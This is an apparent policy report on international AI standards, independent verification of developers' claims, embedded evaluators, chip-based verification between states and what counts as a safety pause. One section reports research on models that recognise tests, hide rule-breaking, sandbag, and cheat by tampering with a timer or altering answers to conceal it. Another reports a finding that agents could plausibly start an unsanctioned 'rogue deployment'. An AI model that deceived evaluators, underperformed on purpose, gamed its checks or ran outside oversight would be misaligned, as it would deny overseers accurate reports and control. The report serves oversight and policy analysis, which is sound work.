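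The premise is weaker for models that stay on the developer's own servers. A government can order the company to withhold such a model from its market, a power the EU's AI Office now has. If the market is large enough, the company may find it cheaper to follow the strict rules everywhere than to maintain two versions, and then the strictest large market sets the standard for everyone. But a ban only stops people in the country that imposes it from using the model, so a criminal in a country with lax rules could still use it to attack a hospital in a country that had banned it.

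If one lax country can put a model within everyone's reach, supporters of common standards face a problem, because a single country that refuses to join can defeat the standard. The countries that joined would have slowed their own developers and might still face the same model.

Supporters usually reply that very few countries have companies capable of building a frontier model, so a standard could cover most of the danger without all 193 UN member states signing it. It would need both the United States and China, though, which is a demanding condition. A standard that only one of them joined would still give the participating countries some time to prepare. If developers outside it were six months behind, those countries would have roughly six months to fix software and prepare hospitals before an equally capable model appeared without the same checks. Whether such a standard is worthwhile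 depends on how well they use those months and whether delaying their own developers lets the outsiders catch up.

### States that cannot test

In his October speech, Narayan recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan compared the inspectorate with the UK AI Security Institute, which has more than a hundred technical experts.

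Few governments could afford the same. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) puts Britain's latest budget increase at £500 million, although that money also has to pay for cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The International Network's ten members include the EU, so they represent 35 countries, which leaves out 158 of the UN's 193 members. China is one of the 158 and clearly has people who can test a model, but most of the others have nothing comparable.

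Besides money and staff, testers need the version of the model without safeguards. A company may see no reason to give it to a small country's government, since a country with few customers has little to bargain with if it asks alone. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly in September that common standards should provide the transparency and access that governments need to prepare, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026).

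One objection is that this premise only justifies sharing results, which Britain could do now by publishing them. But most of the world would still depend on a few laboratories, which would choose the hazards, the languages and the timing. A common standard would give dependent governments something to check a report against, though it wouldn't remove the dependence. Their officials could at least ask why a laboratory skipped a required test or tried a safeguard only in English. In November, Burnham offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries. The offer is useful, but a later British government could withdraw it, whereas an agreed standard could give countries a say in what gets tested.

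The shortage of expertise could also let established companies shape the standards in their own favor. Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model work for the companies that build them, and a committee drafting a standard would need their help. Those companies could propose tests that their own models pass, or tests too expensive for smaller competitors to run. Critics already suspect the largest laboratories of wanting rules for this reason.

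A standard can limit the damage in two ways. It can require the costly tests only for models above a stated level of ability, which would spare small developers of weaker models most of the expense. It can also leave the decisions to public bodies, with companies as advisers, including companies that only use or host models. After its experience in July, Hugging Face would have good reason to insist on a limit on wrongly blocked requests, which a developer writing its own tests might leave out. Neither measure would do much for small developers that reach the frontier. They would have to pay for the full tests, and a government might reasonably subsidise them.

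### Methods, recognition and pass marks

At the November debate, Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and the safeguards that those risks demand. People who ask for "common standards" may mean any of three things:

- **A common method.** Laboratories in different countries run a test and report it in the same way.
- **Mutual recognition.** A government accepts a result from another country's laboratory without repeating the test.
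- **A common pass mark.** The same result triggers the same duty in every country.

Two invented countries, Norland and Sudland, agree on a method for testing hacking ability. It uses 200 newly written tasks, ten tries at each, a fixed computing budget and no safeguards. Norland's laboratory tests a new model, which solves 90 of the 200 tasks, or 45%. Sudland has no laboratory and accepts Norland's report under its own law.

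Many of Norland's hospitals run on old software, so its law requires stronger safeguards before any model that scores above 40% is released. Sudland has newer systems and wants its small businesses to have good AI tools. It sets its threshold at 60% and allows the model on the market immediately if the developer reports serious incidents. The two governments agree about what the model can do but disagree about how much risk to accept. The developer has paid for one test instead of two, and Sudland has a result it could not have produced itself.

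With 200 tasks, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so the model's true score could be below Norland's 40% mark. Norland can decide how to treat such a close result. The margin doesn't affect the result for Sudland, because its mark is well above the top of the range.

Governments have long had an arrangement of this kind for chemicals. A 1981 decision of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, requires members to accept each other's safety data if the laboratory followed agreed test guidelines and good laboratory practice. Each government still decides whether to allow the chemical. Chemicals are an easier case than AI because a substance stays the same from one year to the next.

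The three kinds of agreement also depend on each other. A common pass mark is of little use without a common method, because 40% on Norland's tasks might correspond to 70% on another country's. Without a common method, a government that recognises another country's test results is relying on the laboratory's reputation. Recognition also gives developers an incentive to use the most lenient laboratory, so a careful government would repeat a sample of the tests it accepts.

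Separate pass marks stop working if the developer publishes the model's parameters in Sudland, because people in Norland can then download the model and Norland's 40% rule no longer protects them. They also fail against a hazard that spreads by itself, such as a pandemic, wherever the model runs. The case for a common pass mark is strongest for open-weight models and a few catastrophic hazards. But a common pass mark is also the hardest kind of standard to get, because a government would have to accept an internationally agreed threshold for what its own companies may publish. Russia's deputy ambassador told the Council in September that each state should decide on controls at the national level, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the meeting. That position rules out a common pass mark but not a common testing method.

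National laws already differ widely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global* describes Singapore as relying on voluntary frameworks, testing tools and sector-specific rules, and India as relying on non-binding guidelines that build on existing laws. Either country could adopt a common test method without passing an AI act. In a United Nations transcript, a speaker from the World Intellectual Property Organization took a similar view of AI rules in general, calling harmonization "neither realistic nor entirely necessary" but interoperability essential.

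### Whether the science is ready

Many people who accept all four premises still think it is too early to write a standard, and they can point to how fast the models change. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, Narayan (2026) cited AI Security Institute tests in which the length of the hacking tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The most recent models were well ahead of that trend.

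At that rate, the length grows about fivefold in a year and 28-fold in two. If governments spent two years negotiating a list of tasks, and chose tasks at the limit of what models could do when the talks began, nearly every model would get full marks by the time the list took effect. Governments could then no longer use the test to distinguish dangerous models from merely capable ones.

The science is also unsettled in ways that more frequent updates would not fix. Even the laboratory trial with 153 novices did not settle how much AI helps a beginner. A pass mark set now would be partly a guess. If it were too lax, it could be worse than having none, because governments without laboratories would take a pass as evidence that the model was safe.

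Supporters of early action respond by citing the UN panel's warning that clear evidence may come too late. Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, said in July that the world should not wait for an "AI Hiroshima" before acting (Stan, 2026, *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*). Her comparison is a reason to act quickly, but it doesn't establish what tests should measure, and a rushed test may measure the wrong thing.

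Both sides are partly right, because some parts of a standard go out of date much faster than others. Task lists and pass marks may last only months, but the rules for reporting a test should last for years. These rules would require testers to state how many tries the model got, which safeguards were off, who the comparison group was and how wide the margin of error is. Evidence that models change quickly is not a reason to delay agreeing on them. Early agreement would also help the science mature, since researchers could pool results that they currently cannot compare.

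For the parts of a standard that change quickly, governments could agree on a procedure instead of a number. They might let a technical body replace the test tasks every few months and have each pass mark lapse after a year unless governments renew it. This would give a small group of experts considerable power, which brings back the worry about incumbents. A fixed list of tasks would avoid that problem but would soon be useless.

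### What Britain is asking for

Britain's argument uses all four premises. DSIT, the British technology department, quoted Adam Beaumont, the AI Security Institute's interim director, as saying that because companies develop and deploy advanced AI globally, the approach to evaluating it "has to be global too". Narayan made the point about open models, and Burnham's offer of expertise addresses the shortage of testers. 尚 and 谭 report that Miliband added an economic reason, telling the Council that countries would get the full benefits of AI only if safeguards were in place.

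Burnham has also argued that Britain is well placed to bring other countries together. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, he called it an honest broker and cited its alliance with the United States, its ties with the EU and its cooperation with China, India and Brazil. Britain has its own interest in common standards because its institute would have a large part in writing them.

The "single set" of global standards that Miliband wants could mean any of the three kinds of agreement. The details so far suggest common methods and access more than a common pass mark. On 30 November, Burnham set out four guardrails, none of which includes a number, and he hopes the G20 will adopt them. The guardrails are that people can control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check how developers manage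 those risks, and that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is due to publish more detail before the G20 meets in Miami.

Britain's rules at home are looser than its proposals abroad might suggest. On 28 September, *Artificial Intelligence* (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026), a written question and answer in the House of Lords, set out the government's position that existing regulators oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That works reasonably well for a medical device or a lending decision, but it does little about an agent that breaks out of a developer's test environment, because no customer is using it yet. Two weeks later, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

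## How outsiders could check test results and promises

One of the guardrails that Burnham wants the G20 to adopt would let independent experts check how developers manage risks. Those experts would need to find out whether a developer's test results correctly show what a model can and can't do, and whether developers and governments have kept their promises, such as holding a model back until it passes its tests.

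A developer can keep its promises but publish inaccurate test results, or the reverse. It might test every model for hacking ability, as promised, but publish a wrong score because the model performed below its ability during the test. Or it might report an accurate and alarming score, then release the model despite having promised not to.

### Models that recognise a test

Needham, Edkins and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Current models are much more capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they can probably do this better. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*,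 report that frontier models can often tell when they are being tested. Their software also measures how easily models can spot each test, so that testers can fix or drop the most obvious ones.

A model's ability to recognize a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues looked for covert actions, in which a model breaks a rule and hides it. Extra training cut the rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and Schoen and colleagues found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model does not identify the situation as a test.

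A model can also score below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform on purpose, and a second team could not reliably tell them from honest ones. Briefly training a model on a correct answer brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so a higher score after this training does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

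Models can also raise their scores by cheating. METR reported in June 2025 that o3 had cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of AI research tasks, for instance by tampering with the timer that measured its program's speed. The rate was under 1% on a broader set of software tasks. According to Stanciuc, Bengio told the Security Council in September 2026 that agents had changed their answers to hide their cheating.

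A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise the test. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would misbehave in real use. A well-behaved model always passes the test, and a badly behaved one fails it 90% of the time unless it realises it is being tested. If no model ever recognises the test, a pass lowers the tester's estimate from 20% to about 2%. If a badly behaved model recognises the test 80% of the time and then behaves well, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 17%. Repeating the test adds little if the same clues reveal it each time, so even the three million clean runs that a strict safety claim might require could leave the estimate close to the original 20%.

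### What each level of access reveals

Evaluators can correct for some of these problems if they see more than the model's answers. Someone who uses only the public interface can test the filters ordinary users encounter, but cannot confirm that the company gives everyone else the same model.

An evaluator given a version of the model without safeguards can measure what the model is able to do. If the company also allows further training, the evaluator can try the method that revealed hidden abilities in the sandbagging study. This access creates a new risk for the company, because an outside body can now use the most dangerous version of its product.

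Access to a model's reasoning helps to explain a test result. Many frontier models write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The raw text may include a plan to fool the grader or a remark that the task looks like a test. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR read the raw chains of thought of their most capable internal models. METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it hard to shut down.

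Evidence from a model's chain of thought may be getting weaker. In an October 2026 open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, warned that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Korbak had worked on the cause of one such decline, in OpenAI's Astra models. Evaluators also can't assume that a chain of thought, which the model itself writes, is complete.

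Outsiders with access to a company's staff and records can learn things that no test of the model can show, such as which uses the company monitors, what it did after the last alarm and who approved a risky training run. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this level of access, citing the Hugging Face incident, which a test of the finished model would have come too late to catch. Apollo, which tests models for deception, has an interest in the proposal because it is preparing to do such work itself. METR's investigators read thousands of log entries to reconstruct the incident, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

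Without access to a company's records, outsiders can also do little to check its promises. For example, if a company has promised not to let its own engineers use a model before certain tests are complete, outsiders would need to check the dates in its internal logs.

### Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, eleven days before the Council meeting, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access comparable to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. He committed Anthropic to it whatever its competitors did, and asked governments to require competitors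 to do the same. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that Altman said the same day that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access.

In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Anthropic announced that Faculty, the consulting firm's AI business, would test its models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers.

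Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, reported that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. According to IT之家, six METR staff got company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic told its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues in that team. METR takes no payment for the work and no donations from AI companies or their staff. Anthropic can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information from its reports but can't block publication. At that point OpenAI had not announced a plan of its own. Hiring outside auditors is no longer entirely voluntary in the United States, where the White House has given six companies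 until 31 December to do so.

### The first results from inside Anthropic

METR published its findings on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on computing, headcount and AI use.

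The estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about 1.9 times as fast as before has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The difference might mean that earlier measurements understated Anthropic's progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies. Little of this uncertainty reached the wider public. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) led with the claim that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

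METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to give its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's assessment instead of Anthropic's word. This is an improvement if METR is competent and independent, but it falls well short of letting outsiders check the claim themselves.

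METR's record shows some independence. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

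SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. In its spring exercise with the four companies, METR let any of them withdraw without public notice, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its findings. It explained that it depends on good working relationships with the companies.

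The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law requires bank supervision, and a bank can't remove a supervisor for writing a critical report. Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR. The bad publicity that would follow offers some protection, though less than a statute would. A law that guaranteed access and let the evaluator decide which redactions were justified would address much of this criticism, but not the shortage of staff. Two and a half people can examine only a small part of what a frontier company does.

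Deeper access also means outsiders hold more confidential information that could leak or be stolen. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by codename. METR (2026) also disclosed that thieves stole a key to public models in March and used a substantial amount of its credit, and that intruders probed its systems in May and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case. If a dozen evaluators had the same access to every frontier company, foreign intelligence services would have a dozen more targets.

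### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators rely on employees who are willing to talk, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how freely they can. News broke on 1 October that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of it.

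OpenAI says an investigation found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its policies on sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not connect the dismissals to METR or the incident, and it has not published the specifics.

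Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was working out its policies as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email, which she had been given for recruiting. She said she had asked IT to remove that access and had reported herself within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material, and senior people knew of the work. All three deny leaking to the press.

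Nobody outside OpenAI has enough evidence to settle which account of Korbak's case is right. Both could be true, since an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still tell it something he shouldn't. OpenAI's silence proves little, because companies often keep the details of a dismissal private.

The dispute matters for how embedded evaluation is set up. If the limits on what staff may tell an evaluator are unclear, cautious employees will say less than the company allows, and the evaluator won't know what it missed. The three researchers asked OpenAI to write those limits down and to keep Altman's promise of employee-like access. Clear limits would also protect the company, which could then dismiss someone for a real leak without appearing to punish candour.

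### Counting chips between rival states

Giving evaluators the same kind of access as employees is a poor model for checks between governments. The United States is unlikely to let Chinese evaluators work inside Anthropic, and China is unlikely to admit Americans to its laboratories. Amodei made coordination with authoritarian governments the last of his three steps and warned that checking their compliance would be difficult.

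Researchers have therefore looked for something a rival can count from further away, and most have settled on the specialised chips that train and run large models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers three aims: locating the chips, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that a model evaluation is authentic. It uses the amount of computing in a training run as a stand-in for danger, because the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for states to negotiate over safety directly.

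Two rival states might agree not to carry out any training run above 10^26 operations without outside tests. If one chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of that size takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A state with 30,000 hidden chips could finish it in a little over three months, while a state with 3,000 would need more than two and a half years. Inspectors could therefore tolerate a few small hidden stores of chips, but they would have to find a large one within weeks. They would also have to lower the limit regularly, because developers keep learning to get the same ability from less computing.

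Each state would begin by declaring its data centres, chips and large training runs. A declaration can't detect violations by itself, but other states could compare it with their own intelligence, and if they later found an unlisted site, that would be plain evidence of a violation. Declarations would also reveal the location and size of every site, including any that the military uses. States could exchange these lists now if they agreed which chips to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce such agreements, covers AI accelerators but leaves out ordinary processors and gaming chips, which a determined cheat might try to use.

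Next, each side would check the other's totals against manufacturers' sales records, serial numbers, satellite images and electricity use. A hidden site with 30,000 chips might draw around 45 megawatts, which is hard to conceal from anyone monitoring the power grid. Ten sites of 3,000 chips each would be much harder to spot. Even a 1% undercount in a state with three million chips would miss 30,000, which is enough for the forbidden run. Accounting can show a country's total computing power and who its customers are, but nothing about its models. Satellite and power monitoring already work to some extent, but there is no full register of chips, and creating one would require help from every manufacturer, including Chinese ones. Export controls make this harder, because a country that relies on smuggled chips has a strong reason not to declare them.

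Inspectors on site could count the chips, read the serial numbers and compare the records of past work with the declaration. They could catch a false count and perhaps a disguised training run. They might also see the design of a model, customers' data or military projects, which makes inspection the most intrusive of these methods. Governments have learned how to run inspections through nuclear and chemical arms control, so the main obstacle is political. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, but that none has ever taken place. A government that demands one has to accuse another in public and may have to reveal the source of its suspicion. Routine visits to declared sites would probably be easier to agree on, but they would not uncover undeclared ones.

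### Checks built into hardware, and whistleblowers

A count of chips doesn't reveal what the chips are doing. Training a large model requires thousands of them to exchange data constantly, whereas answering users' questions can take place in much smaller groups. A device on the network cables could detect the difference. A more ambitious version would work in three steps:

- The data centre keeps a sealed record of its work, with a digital fingerprint of each stage that nobody can alter later without detection.
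- Inspectors choose a few stages at random.
- A computer that both sides trust repeats those stages and checks that the fingerprints match.

Anyone cheating would have to falsify the record without knowing which parts inspectors would check. The inspectors would learn whether the declared work took place, ideally without seeing the model. Each side would still worry that the other had hidden a spying tool or an off switch in the equipment.

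Cryptography can prove that a calculation followed the rules without revealing its contents, but for now this takes too much computing to be practical. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives a rough estimate of 500,000 times the computing used for the original calculation, so proving one second of work would take almost six days. Existing cryptographic methods also reveal the model's architecture, which developers guard closely. Hardware checks are the least ready of the methods here, since engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of them.

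Whistleblowers can report violations that instruments may miss, such as a secret data centre, a false declaration or a forbidden use of a model that a chip count would not reveal. If 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the figure falls to 18%. Both figures assume that each person decides independently, which is optimistic, because one harsh punishment can silence everybody at once. Whistleblowers can also expose secrets unrelated to the agreement, and a government may treat them as spies. Countries could set up secure reporting channels and legal protection immediately, but these would help least in the states where rivals most need whistleblowers.

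*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends several largely independent layers of verification, from features built into chips to whistleblower programmes, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. This is sensible engineering, but governments might not accept so much intrusion. *How to Catch a GPU* assesses only whether the methods are technically feasible, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that cooperation may be unnecessary if the United States keeps its lead through export controls and very strong protection of its models against theft.

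Limits on how a state uses AI are harder to verify than limits on training. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, and a state can switch a data centre from serving hospitals to planning a cyberattack within hours. States could more easily verify a narrower promise to run only models that have passed an agreed test. The evaluator would record a fingerprint of the model it tested, and a trusted device in the data centre would confirm that the model in use had the same fingerprint. This would prove that the state was running the tested model, but not that the model had behaved normally during the test.

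## What counts as a safety pause

An evaluator can check a promise to pause only if the promise is specific enough to break. A safety pause is a delay or halt in training, internal use or release that lasts until a stated safety condition holds. Anyone who proposes one has to settle five things:

- what stops: training, use inside the company, or release
- what triggers it
- who decides
- how long it lasts
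- what ends it

News reports often blur the difference between delaying training and pausing release. The headline of *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) is about release, but the article is about a delay in training. Anthropic had done both. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful use. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that models already on sale stay available.

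Delaying a model's pretraining, the first stage of training, protects against different risks than delaying its release. A model cannot harm anyone before pretraining begins, but a finished model that a company has not released can still break out of a test or be stolen.

### What people call a pause

People use the word for several quite different arrangements:

- In a delayed release, a developer finishes a model and keeps it from all outside users for a time.
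- In a staged release, selected users get the model first and the developer widens access later.
- In a conditional commitment to stop, a developer promises to halt if a model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready. Nothing stops on the day of the promise.
- In an industry-wide slowdown, all the leading developers keep working but improve their models more slowly.
- In a moratorium, a government or an agreement between developers forbids some kind of work until a set date or event.

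Amodei wants a slowdown but opposes a moratorium. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In his September essay, he explained that pacing means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it, not that training halts. Such a slowdown includes a safety pause only if some work has to wait for a stated result.

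*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a frontier developer stop certain research and development when its model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would hear about the failure and stop related work. They would all resume only after putting precautions in place and reaching set safety thresholds. A company would have to tell its competitors that it had built something dangerous, and they would have to stop even though their own models had not failed any tests. In the mildest of the proposal's four versions, joining is voluntary and only public pressure holds developers to it.

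Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes a letter from 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development later, but did not ask for a slowdown now.

### Five cases compared

The best-known pauses and proposals differ on nearly every feature:

| Case | What stops | Trigger | Who decides | How long | What ends it |
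|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | None; it was to start at once | Developers, or governments if developers refuse | At least six months | No stated test result |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General release | Hacking ability | Anthropic | Open-ended | Software makers have had time to prepare |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Development and release | A very capable model, plus conditions about competitors | Anthropic | As long as necessary | A strong safety argument, or the loss of Anthropic's lead |
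| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Advanced AI development | The bill becomes law | Congress, then a new regulator | Open-ended | The regulator has rules and model reviews in place |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Pretraining of the next generation | No specific incident | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |

More than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed the 2023 letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments", according to a text from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a separate bill, quotes the signatories' call for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and covered all key actors. Developers continued training after the letter was published.

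Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra months well. The models of that time could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so they offered little to study. He thinks today's models provide plenty of evidence about what goes wrong. His objection is a good one for alignment research, but developers could have built secure test environments and ways to report incidents without a stronger model, and they badly needed both by the summer of 2026.

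Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed a later appeal for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. The appeal set no duration. These conditions are sensible, but somebody would have to decide when scientists agreed, and a few determined dissenters could keep the question open for decades.

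### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, to give the software industry time to prepare. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco were among the companies that could test the model against their own products.

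This resembled the first step of a staged release, but Anthropic had announced no second step. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company published a 244-page model card without any plan to sell the model. Wider access came through later models. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* dates the general release of Claude Fable 5.1 to 1 September and lists the Preview as still limited to Glasswing partners. Stronger successors arrived within five months, so the restriction evidently did not stop training.

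The condition for ending the restriction was also unusual because it concerned other people's software, so Anthropic could not meet it by improving the model. Nobody could say exactly when the industry was ready, since some hospitals run old machines that may never receive a patch. Even so, when a partner fixed a flaw in those months, nobody could later use a similar model to exploit it on an updated system. This is probably the best example so far of a delay that did some good, and it worked because the partners had a list of specific things to fix.

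### How Anthropic's promise to stop changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a conditional commitment to stop, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also read the old policy as containing a commitment to pause. The rewritten policy that Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February dropped this commitment.

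Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

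Two promises to delay remain in the current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026. Both apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
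- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until it matches them.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. That situation worries people most, and it may be the present one. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in November that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that nobody else was close.

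The policy therefore probably did not require the delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November. The company relied on its freedom to pause whenever it considers that appropriate, which Anthropic (2026) had spelled out in April. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December. Amodei hopes to formalize the new steps over time, but for now the company can drop them without amending the policy.

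Anthropic also narrowed the trigger in July. The April version compared the pace of AI progress with what it would have been without much help from AI. Under the July version, a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools have made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic argues that in such a case the trend might well continue without accelerating. That argument is reasonable as forecasting, but the revision also shows that a developer can change the threshold that is supposed to stop it.

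Critics saw the February rewrite as a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some now regard all such commitments by AI companies as worthless. The person who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause unilaterally.

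Withdrawing a promise openly is in some ways better than breaking it later under pressure. But outsiders had good reason to believe the earlier wording, and they will reasonably trust the next promise less. A developer could reduce that problem by agreeing to give, say, six months' notice before weakening a promise. It could still change its mind, but it couldn't suddenly drop the promise when a dangerous model was ready.

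Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer are mainly responsible for decisions under the policy. If they justify going ahead largely by citing the risks other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve.

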